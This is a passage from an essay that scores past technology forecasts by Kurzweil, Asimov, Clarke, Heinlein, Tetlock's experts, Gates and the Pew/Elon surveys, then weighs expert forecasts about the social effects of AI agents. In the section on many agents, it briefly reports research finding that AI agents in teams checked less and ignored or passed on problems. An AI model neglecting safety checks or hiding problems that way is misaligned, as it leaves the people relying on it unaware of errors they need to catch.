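Kurzweil's forecast that cables would be disappearing by 2009 would count as "happened in part" on the scale used for the surveys. Many people had a wireless mouse in 2009, but nearly every desktop display still had a cable. Luu probably judged the forecast too harshly, because he worked from Wikipedia's paraphrase, which left out the list of devices, and tested whether cables had already disappeared instead of whether they were disappearing. Kurzweil forecast that cables would have "almost completely disappeared" by 2019, which suggests that he meant 2009 as a halfway stage. But he ignored displays when he graded his own forecast.

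He graded his speech recognition forecast even more generously. He had predicted that people would create most text by dictating it, and he marked this "partially correct" while conceding that most text was not dictated, which makes partial credit hard to justify.

Kurzweil's score also depends on how a grader divides his book into separate predictions. He predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil half marks.

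The instructions in the companion post to *Assessing Kurzweil* told volunteers to allow Kurzweil two extra years and not to penalise trivial predictions, but also not to give ambiguous ones the benefit of the doubt. Luu objects to adding up all the volunteers' ratings, because people chose which questions to skip. When he instead averaged the ratings for each 2019 statement, only 3 of the 105 were rated "true". He also distrusts the volunteers, who came largely from the online forum LessWrong.

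For 2009, the volunteers' range of 30% to 42% is still the most credible of these figures, because several people graded the forecasts using the book's own wording and none of them had written the book. Luu's 7% is not directly comparable, because it includes the forecasts for 2019, which went much worse. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) called Kurzweil's predictions surprisingly good and his own assessment of them very inaccurate. The judgement about his assessment is safer, because nobody in 1999 asked other well-informed people about the same statements, which leaves no comparison to show that his predictions were surprisingly good.

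The volunteers' ratings for 2019 also suggest where his method worked. All of them rated the same five statements false, all about lifelike virtual reality, including its use for medical examinations and sex. The two statements they rated truest were that a human underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a major political and social issue. Both are social forecasts that an existing problem would last, and neither depends on his theory of accelerating technology.

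### Three science fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about technology far in the future. For *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), he commissioned a small research firm, Arb Research, to grade the forecasts of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He tried to avoid choosing forecasters for their success, so he picked three who had thought hard about the future but were famous for their stories rather than for the accuracy of their forecasts.

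Arb took predictions from the nonfiction of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. Most were about technology, and many reached decades ahead. Arb sorted them into right, wrong, and "ambiguous or near miss". When that last group is excluded, Asimov and Clarke were right slightly less than half the time and Heinlein about a quarter of the time. Leech (2022) concluded in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

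Luu thinks even this is too generous, because it leaves out near misses, which should count as misses. He also found that some passages marked "unambiguously right" were hardly predictions, such as a series of questions about whether computers would make sport less interesting to watch or bet on. But he accepts that the three writers did clearly better than the futurists on Wikipedia's list. This is evidence against using fame to judge who forecasts well, since those futurists were famous specifically for predicting the future.

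### Experts, simple rules and trained forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these grading problems by asking the questions himself. From the 1980s he collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They gave probabilities for events with clear outcomes, such as a leader losing power, usually one to five years ahead. His 2005 book about the project, *Expert Political Judgment*, became famous for the claim that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

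Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, reject that summary because the book did not show that specialists were guessing. It did find that specialists struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields. When they forecast changes of leader, policy or economic conditions, they also had trouble beating the simple rule that events will go on happening as often as they have in the past.

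Tetlock also found that forecasters' style of thinking mattered more than their credentials. "Foxes", who combined many smaller ideas and changed their minds more readily, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who explained everything through one large theory. He borrowed both terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Luu used very different material and reached much the same conclusion about relying on big ideas. He says he had nearly finished his study before he read other people's evaluations.

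From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led a team in a forecasting tournament run by the research arm of the American intelligence agencies. Thousands of volunteers answered questions about world events, most of which were settled within a year. About an hour's training in probability improved their accuracy by roughly 10%. According to the Long Now Foundation's (2015) summary of a talk by Tetlock, working in teams and giving extra weight to the best forecasters' predictions also helped.

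Another method was to push the group's average away from 50%. Suppose five people each have a different piece of evidence that a government will fall, and each puts the chance at 66%. Someone with all five pieces would be more confident than any of them, so the average is too cautious.

The tournament also tested whether forecasting skill lasts. After each year the organisers named the top 2% "superforecasters". About 70% of them were still in the top group a year later, whereas hardly any would have been by luck alone.

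Tetlock also asked small groups in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 2022 he could mark the longest-range forecasts. Some questions were about which countries would openly become nuclear powers. Others, asked only in 1997, were about which countries' borders would change. These things change slowly, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

| Average Brier score (lower is better) | Specialists | Others |
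|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The specialists were clearly better on nuclear weapons. Predicting no change anywhere would have scored about 0.08. The specialists had no advantage on borders, although both groups beat a rule that used the true rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

Tetlock and colleagues split the Brier score into three parts to see where the nuclear specialists gained:

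Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Calibration measures how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates the cases where something happens from those where it doesn't. Someone who gave every country the same 12% chance of becoming a nuclear power within 25 years would have been almost perfectly calibrated, because about 12% did, but would have had no resolution. The specialists and the others were about equally well calibrated, but the specialists' resolution was twice as high, 0.046 against 0.023, because they were better at picking out countries that would become nuclear powers, such as Pakistan.

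The samples were small, with 13 people in 1988, four of them nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997. They answered in steps of 10 percentage points, and often quickly, so 65% of their answers were zero. The result also depends on how events turned out. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had openly acquired a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

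Specialists in weapons programmes could watch for reactors and enrichment plants, which take years to build. There may be no equally good early sign that a border will move, and most social effects seem to lack one too. Forecasts of social effects are also harder to score than forecasts of nuclear tests, because a change such as a decline in trust does not happen on a particular date.

### Bill Gates on society

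Gates is a good test of whether someone who understands a technology deeply can also predict its effects, because in 1995 he wrote about both. In May he sent his executives a memo, "The Internet Tidal Wave", which Luu counts among the best forecasts of the period. In November he published *The Road Ahead*, a book for general readers that he wrote with Myhrvold and the journalist Peter Rinearson.

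The best-known technical forecast in Bill Gates's *The Road Ahead* is the "wallet PC", a pocket device for messages, maps, tickets and digital money, much like a smartphone. The first edition was less accurate about the internet, which it treated as a forerunner of the "information highway". Gates revised the book heavily a year later.

His social forecasts have no firm deadlines. He joked in the foreword that in ten years his correct predictions would seem obvious and the rest funny. The verdicts below are based on a twenty-year deadline, the end of 2015.

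| Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Friction-free capitalism": buyers compare everything, and many middlemen go | Online sales were about 7% of American retail, and travel agents had roughly halved since 2000, but Amazon and Uber were new middlemen | Happened in part |
| Software tailors lessons to each pupil, and teachers stay essential | Most American classes still worked through the same lesson together | Tailoring: did not happen. Teachers: happened |
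| People keep up with distant friends and find others who share their interests | 62% of American adults used Facebook | Happened |
| People do not shut themselves away at home | Americans spent about eight more days a year at home in 2012 than in 2003 | Happened in part |
| More people work from home, and big cities lose some of their pull | Under 5% of American workers worked mainly at home, and most big cities were growing | Home working: happened in part. Cities: did not happen |
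| Voters go on electing representatives rather than deciding issues online | They did | Happened |

Gates correctly forecast that teachers and elected representatives would keep their jobs, but assuming no change would have given the same answer. His forecast about distant friends extended what people with email were already doing. His forecasts of institutional change, in schools, shops and cities, were at most partly right. His record looks much like that of the institute that imagined the electronic home of 1998, although he had a software company to learn from and the institute did not.

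Gates's most revealing error was about middlemen. In the same book, he described how a popular product can take over a market, a process that Brian Arthur had analysed and that had made Gates's own company rich. He understood this process well but applied it to operating systems and not to the online market, where he seems to have expected a shopper's paradise rather than a few dominant websites.

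Six forecasts by one man, picked out thirty years later, can't show which forecasters did better. But they fit Luu's praise of the memos, which were about software, competitors and standards, the things Gates dealt with every day.

### What helps, and with which questions

**Knowledge of the field.** Wise found that American experts were no more accurate within their own subjects, while Luu thinks deep knowledge separates good forecasters from bad ones. The nuclear and border questions suggest that both can be right, because expertise helps only where experts can see something that others can't. For second-order effects, knowing the affected institution may be more useful than knowing the technology. Justin Reich and Peter Levine were accurate about schools and civic groups, which they studied, and Carey based his forecast of home working on what workers wanted. These examples are only suggestive,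 since it is easy to find people who fit the pattern once the outcomes are known.

**Following trends** works best for forecasting cost and capability, as Albright's results for computing showed. It works badly when forecasters pick a trend that suits their case. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual rate at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up. American life expectancy rose by less than two years over the next decade.

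Tetlock and Luu agree that people with one big idea forecast badly, and this is the best-supported finding about method. Part of the reason may be which forecasters become well known. A speaker with a single bold theory is easier to book than one who sees several competing influences, so famous futurists are probably not typical even of people with big ideas.

Yegge marked his own predictions more harshly than Luu did, but futurists who sell forecasts tend to mark their own more generously than others do. Andy Hines, in *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, rated 66% of his own team's forecasts correct and another 22% essentially correct, close to Kurzweil's figures. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made generous marking harder for himself. In 2018 he published predictions, each with an earliest or latest year, and he marks them in public every January (Brooks 2020, *Predictions Scorecard,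 2020 January 01*). Nobody has shown that keeping score makes long-range forecasters better, though. Someone who predicts ten years ahead waits ten years for the first results, and gets perhaps three more rounds in a career.

Kurzweil co-founded Singularity University, which according to IEEE Spectrum charged $15,000 for a nine-day executive course, so he had commercial reasons to make bold forecasts and grade them generously. People who bet on their forecasts have a reason to be cautious. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against other people's extreme claims. In one, he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and won by a month. Luu points out that a forecaster using this method will never predict a big change until it is almost certain. The method protects well against hype, but it would not have led anyone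 to predict feeds ranked by engagement.

Nobody has yet shown repeatable skill at forecasting second-order effects. Superforecasters kept their skill over time, but mostly on questions that could be answered within a year. Experts who were right about one social effect of the internet were often wrong about another. For example, Stowe Boyd's forecast that the web would fragment held up much better than his forecast that taxi and truck drivers would disappear.

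A proper test would repeatedly ask the same people questions with set dates and clear measures, and record a probability for each answer. Choosing the measures is hard because, as Open Philanthropy notes, figures that an agency collects reliably today may not be available decades later. Pew and Elon came closer to such a test than anyone else, since they invited many of the same people to successive surveys from 2004. But they asked respondents to choose a side rather than give a probability. Many respondents also stayed anonymous, and the reports give only totals and selected comments, so readers can't follow one person's answers from 2004 to 2014 to see whether the people who were right the first time were right again.

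## What the record implies for forecasts about AI agents

Experts are now forecasting the social effects of AI agents, which use software, accounts or other tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. Most of these forecasts can't be scored until some time between 2030 and 2040, but we can already judge how easy they will be to score and whether they repeat the mistakes of the forecasts about the internet.

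### Agents in late 2026

Besides suggesting a restaurant, as a chatbot can, an AI agent can check the user's calendar, book the table and email the guests. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). Their main rival is Meta's agent, Muse (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots and Muse can both access a user's email, logins and calendar (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*).

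Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). That is under 3% of the two countries' population, and some of those people presumably tried it only once.

The research organisation METR measures how long a task AI agents can manage. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the length at up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and found it doubling about every 3.6 months. Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. When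 METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### What Elon's respondents expect by 2035

Elon University kept canvassing experts, at first with Pew Research Center and later through its own Imagining the Digital Future Center. For *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), Pew asked 540 experts whether AI systems in 2035 would let people easily control most of the decisions that technology helps them make, and 56% said no. The only answers were yes and no, so someone who expected people to control their shopping agents but not their bank's lending software had to give one answer for both.

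*Experts' views on being human in 2035* (2025) reports the answers of 301 experts whom the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked about twelve human traits at the start of 2025. Half expected more harm than good to people's willingness to think deeply, while 21% expected the reverse. The split was 50% to 14% on social and emotional intelligence and 45% to 14% on mental well-being. Optimists outnumbered pessimists only on curiosity, decision-making and creativity. The center writes that "most of these experts" expected mostly negative change in the other nine traits, but fewer than half did for seven of them.

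In Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* (2025), 50% of respondents expected AI's overall effect on being human to be for better and worse in fairly equal measure, a forecast that almost any outcome in 2035 would fit. Another 23% expected changes mostly for the worse, and 16% mostly for the better.

The next canvassing, which closed in February 2026, drew 386 replies after more than 4,000 direct invitations. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* shows that 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life within ten years. More than half expected it to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activity and decisions. They were almost evenly divided on whether people would be more satisfied than dissatisfied with this.

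These questions are harder to score than the ones Pew and Elon asked in 2004. A scorer could check whether most Americans voted online by 2014. Because no agency tracks how well adults think about their own thinking, and no one will be able to say how well they would have done it without AI, a scorer would have to mark nearly every answer to the AI questions "cannot be judged".

### A panel that gives probabilities

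The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, has come closer to providing the test that earlier surveys did not. In June 2025 it began asking the same experts for numerical forecasts about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, with 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

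| Measure | Earlier level | Median expert's forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours in which generative AI helps | 4.1% (November 2024) | 18% |
| Adults who use AI every day for company or emotional support | 6% | 15% |
| Share of US electricity that AI uses | 1% | 7% |
| Private investment in AI worldwide | $130 billion (2024) | $260 billion |

The forecast for work hours is close to a straight-line projection. The economists who estimated the share at 4.1% later estimated it at 5.7% for August 2025. If it kept rising at that pace, it would reach about 17% by the end of 2030. The panellists saw an earlier estimate of 2% for the starting level, so they thought they were predicting a ninefold increase, when it was closer to fourfold.

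Changing the measure could distort the score for the companionship forecast. The panel predicted daily use in 2030. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 27% of American adults who use the internet had used AI for some kind of companionship in the previous six months. Comparing that figure with the panel's could make it seem that AI companionship had already passed the 2030 forecast.

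Everything in the table is about use, money or electricity. The panel has said less about how people will treat one another once AI is common, and its answers on that subject look more like Elon's. In the spring of 2026, 68% of the experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next twenty years, and 58% expected it to make them better at difficult decisions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. These forecasts give the direction of each change but not its size or a way to measure it.

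Even careful forecasters can confuse a share with a probability. Murphy and colleagues report a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 will be "rapid", but the panellists had been predicting what share of the panel would call it rapid in 2030. A panellist could doubt that progress will be rapid and still expect many colleagues to say it was. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a critic writing as titotal explained the mistake and the institute revised its report.

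The panel's most useful question about a social effect is on online crime, because it has a date, a starting figure and a source that publishes every year. Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to online crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median expert forecast for 2031 of $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The institute's summary does not compare these forecasts with the recent trend. If losses kept doubling every three years, as they did from 2022 to 2025, they would pass $80 billion in 2031, so the experts expect growth to slow even if AI improves quickly. They may be right, since few trends of this kind last nine years, but anyone scoring the forecasts in 2032 should compare them with continued doubling as well as with no change.

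The wording of another question has already excluded a relevant event. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count because Anthropic had already released both.

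### How earlier forecasts about AI turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about threats to humanity. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the same institute, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the advances AI went on to make.

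| What happened | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the last of these, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% earns a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50, and they expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. In both fields the subject experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters. This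 made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology, so their better results on AI may partly reflect general optimism about their own subjects.

Experts continued to underestimate AI progress. In April and May 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel forecast that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time, up from 1.5 hours. Before the survey had closed, METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In 2025 the median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The median forecast earns a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but the quarter of the experts who gave a chance below 30% did much worse, with scores above 0.49.

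This evidence doesn't show whether experts also underestimate AI's social effects, because the 38 questions covered weapons, energy and AI's abilities, not how people or institutions would change. The older surveys suggest that forecasters tend to expect social effects too soon. In 2014, for example, some respondents thought machines would have cut total employment by 2025. Experts could therefore expect AI to gain abilities years later than it does, while still expecting it to change schools years too soon.

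The institute found two more reasons for modesty about forecasts. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assume nothing changes or that trends continue. The forecasters who were most accurate about the near future also did not hold distinctive views about dangers later this century, so we cannot use their record to decide whose long-range warnings to believe.

### When many agents meet

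METR's figures describe one model working on one task. Second-order effects start when many people use agents and respond to each other's agents. Suppose one fan's agent checks for returned concert tickets every second and gets her a seat. If a million fans do the same, each has about the same chance as before, the seller's website becomes very slow, and the seller brings in new rules to keep agents out. A forecaster can't work out what those rules will be just from knowing that an agent can buy a ticket.

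Researchers have begun to measure group effects of this kind while agents are still new. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification. Letting agents chat as a group or criticise one another's work did not reliably help.

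In *Worse Together*, from the same month, Paliskara and colleagues simulated four settings in which users share a resource. The group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. An experiment on one agent at a time would have missed this, just as experiments on one person's feed can miss how feeds affect politicians.

Neither study includes people. In a real office, staff would notice that the agents had stopped checking and would do the checking themselves, or would stop too. *Worse Together* also uses a single shared agent as its comparison, so it doesn't settle whether people with agents manage a resource worse than people without them. Having one agent for everybody would create another problem from the list of missed effects, because a few firms would hold great power.

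Companies that build the models could supply some of the missing evidence, but they publish little of it. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 of the reports that developers issue with new models. The reports' coverage of social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. In interviews, developers said they give such reporting low priority unless it helps sell the product or they are required to do it. The review left out effects on trust, inequality and work because those depend on how people use a model after its release.

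### Who pays the agent

Forecasters missed the engagement-ranked feed partly because they did not ask what a company would do with a feed that advertisers paid for. None of the AI forecasts described above covers who will pay for agents.

David Clark, the MIT engineer who was right in 2006 about languages online, said in *As AI Spreads, Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) that the best thing that could happen by 2035 would be for companies to give up advertising and charge their users. He was describing what an optimist would have to imagine, not forecasting that it would happen.

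Dots subscribers pay, but a subscription doesn't rule out other income. When OpenAI introduced shopping inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged sellers a small fee on each purchase. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertisers. Suppose two hotels suit a traveller equally well, and one pays the agent's owner a 15% commission while the other pays 5%. She would see both hotels on a search page, perhaps with one marked as an advertisement, but may see only the booking if she uses an agent.

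This harm would differ from that of feeds, because an agent that earns commissions does better if its user stops looking at the screen. A forecaster who expects the feed's faults to return could be as wrong as John Monberg, who foresaw dominant firms but thought they would own the physical network. Researchers can test for this harm directly by giving an agent the same request many times, with and without a commission, and comparing the prices it accepts.

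### Who answers for mistakes

The phrase "influence, guide or control" in the 2026 canvassing bundles three different claims. A weather forecast influences whether someone takes an umbrella without controlling that decision. A respondent who expects AI to influence nearly every decision but control none gives the same answer as one who expects people to lose control altogether.

"Control" also needs to be split into separate questions, as the scoring of the 2006 statement on autonomous technology showed. If an agent buys the wrong flight, these include at least whether the traveller approved the purchase, whether she could have stopped it, and who pays for the ticket. Approving every purchase might not protect her from losses, and she could get her money back for purchases she never approved.

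The law on the last question is only beginning to form. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger, Jake Moffatt, after its chatbot gave him wrong advice about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Because the case involved a company's own chatbot, the ruling offers little guidance on cases where a customer's agent misreads a website and buys something from a company that did nothing wrong.

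### Warnings that few people share

Nearly 200 of the experts in Elon's 2025 canvassing wrote essays, and some of their warnings will probably look farsighted in 2035. Paul Saffo expects the first multi-trillion-dollar corporation to employ only the executives and board members the law requires. Eric Saund expects AI advisers and companions to compete for people's "time, attention and allegiance". In the 2026 canvassing, Louis Rosenberg, who worked on early virtual reality, called AI systems all-seeing and all-hearing outsiders that their users do not control.

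Rosenberg's warning is the best reasoned because, like the Institute for the Future's 1982 warning about videotex, it applies to any two-way service. An agent that books and buys for someone needs access to that person's accounts, whichever company runs it and however the technology changes. Saffo's and Saund's forecasts depend much more on what firms and customers choose to do.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports disagreement better than the canvassings did, because it publishes the spread of answers as well as the median. For example, a quarter of its experts answered above 81% on the mathematics question, and another quarter answered below 30%. The institute will also be able to check later whether the same people are repeatedly right. But even a good warning gets no estimate if nobody turns it into a question.

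Probability forecasts are becoming cheaper and faster to get. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, whereas a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Someone could now rewrite each of Elon's essays as a dated question and get a probability for it. A regulator would most want answers to conditional questions, such as how much fraud would rise if banks let agents make payments, but it is less clear how well the systems handle these. Their record on standard questions also doesn't show that they can forecast social effects ten years ahead.

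### Is the internet a fair comparison?

All these lessons assume that agents will spread through society somewhat as the internet did. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend that assumption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, making useful products and adopting those products. They argue that adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws can change. They give the example of factory owners, who gained little when they first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades as well.

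The scored forecasts mostly support people who expect AI agents to change society slowly. Schools in 2014 looked much like schools in 2004, and working from home became common only during a pandemic, long after the equipment was good enough. Most of the institute's panel also seems to see AI this way. When its experts compared AI's likely impact by 2040 with that of earlier inventions, the most common choice was a "technology of the century", such as electricity. But on average they gave a 35% chance that the impact would be larger, like that of agriculture or even the rise of humans.

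The argument on the other side is partly about speed. A task length that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. If that continued, the tasks agents could manage would become a thousand times longer during the three years it took to pass a law. Agents also need no new wires. In 1998 a family that wanted the internet usually had to buy a computer first, whereas Dots and Muse work through phones and accounts people already have.

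The other part of the argument is that AI helps to build its successors. Engineers used the internet to improve the internet, but they still had to do the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up research inside one leading company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and its judgment that AI's own work probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so outsiders cannot judge how far to trust the estimate.

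Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of that and still be right about AI's effects on society, since faster invention does not make a hospital sign a contract sooner. The main disagreement is over whether AI can also speed up adoption. AI might retrain staff and redesign their work, or run new firms, like the one Saffo imagines, that take customers from slower ones. These tasks are open-ended and hard to check, and METR found models weakest at tasks of that kind. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that this weakness did not surprise him, Newsroom America reports. The weakness could disappear within a few years, which would make the comparison with electricity much less convincing.

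For now, the internet's history seems a good guide to the kinds of effects forecasters overlook and to how slowly institutions move. It is much less useful for predicting when changes will happen, especially when people can adopt something without an institution's permission.

### Experiments on technologies that do not exist yet

If forecasts of social effects are unreliable, researchers could try to observe the effects early instead. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes doing this for technologies that nobody has built yet. The experimenter simulates the future technology, randomly assigns volunteers to different versions of it, and records what they do. The aim is to escape Collingridge's dilemma by learning about the effects while the technology is still easy to change.

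Their best-known example is their own work on driverless cars. From 2016 they asked people whom a car should spare when it cannot avoid a crash. People wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but they wanted to buy one that put its passengers first. One version of the experiment, the Moral Machine, collected over 40 million decisions from around the world.

Well before ChatGPT, other researchers had people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with machine agents. In this game, two players each gain by cheating but do better over time if both cooperate. People cooperated less with a cooperative machine than with a person, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. Hardly any of the forecasts consider how users will treat agents. If people cheat one another's agents as freely as they cheated these machines, companies may design agents to guard against cheating, and dealings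 between strangers could become harder.

Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge the method's main weakness. Any experiment may fail to predict behaviour outside the laboratory, but these results can't yet be checked because the world they concern doesn't exist and may never exist. Volunteers have to imagine how they would feel about an unfamiliar machine in an unfamiliar society, and people often misjudge how they will feel even in situations they know well.

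Choosing what to simulate raises the same difficulty as choosing survey statements, because somebody has to think of a question about the future before an experiment can test how people answer it. The Moral Machine was about a rare dilemma that philosophers already found interesting. When driverless taxis reached San Francisco, however, the city complained about cars that stopped in the road and blocked fire engines.

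The method suits AI agents better than most inventions because agents already exist, so researchers only need to simulate a situation in which everyone has one. They could give agents to all the staff in some offices and to nobody in others, then record over a year who checks whose work. Orben and colleagues designed a similar trial for social media in Bradford. A trial of agents will become harder to run as people acquire their own.

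### One claim, three questions

Until results from such trials are available, forecasters can at least write questions that someone can later score. In Elon University's 2025 canvassing, Rabia Yasmeen suggested that by 2035 AI agents could do up to six hours of digital chores a day, which would let people "shift this energy to spiritual, emotional and experiential aspects of life".

That forecast combines three claims: that people will use agents, that agents will save them time, and that people will spend the time on something better. A saving of ten minutes would also count as "up to six hours". Outside paid work, people don't have six hours to save. Americans spend only about an hour a day on shopping, household paperwork, calls and email combined, according to the government's American Time Use Survey. The questions below therefore set much smaller thresholds.

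| Question | Measure | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| In October 2035, will at least half of American adults have had an AI agent send a message, make a booking or buy something for them in the past week? | A national poll that repeats the same wording every year from 2027 | No change from 2027, and the trend of the first three polls |
| In 2035, will Americans spend at least 15 minutes a day less than in 2024 on shopping, household paperwork, calls, mail and email? | American Time Use Survey | No change from 2024, and the trend from 2014 to 2024 |
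| In 2035, will Americans spend at least 10 minutes a day more than in 2024 socialising? | American Time Use Survey | No change from 2024, when the average was about 35 minutes, and the trend since 2003, which is downward |

Socialising is only a stand-in for the "spiritual, emotional and experiential", which no survey measures. Someone who spent the saved time praying or walking alone would count as evidence against the claim. But adding more activities to the third question would make it test several things at once again.

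None of the three questions addresses whether agents caused the change. Scenarios like those the Forecasting Research Institute uses would partly fix this. Forecasters could answer the third question twice, first assuming that the answer to the first is yes and then assuming that it is no. The gap between their answers would show how much they expect the outcome to depend on agents, though some of the gap could reflect other differences between a world full of agents and one without them. Testing whether agents caused the change would still require a comparison like the one between offices.

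Suppose a forecaster gives the three questions probabilities of 80%, 30% and 5%. If by 2035 most people use agents but have saved little time and socialise no more than before, her Brier scores would be 0.04, 0.09 and 0.0025. If Elon had asked her about Yasmeen's whole claim as a single statement, she would have ticked "disagree", and so would someone who thought that hardly anyone would ever use an agent.
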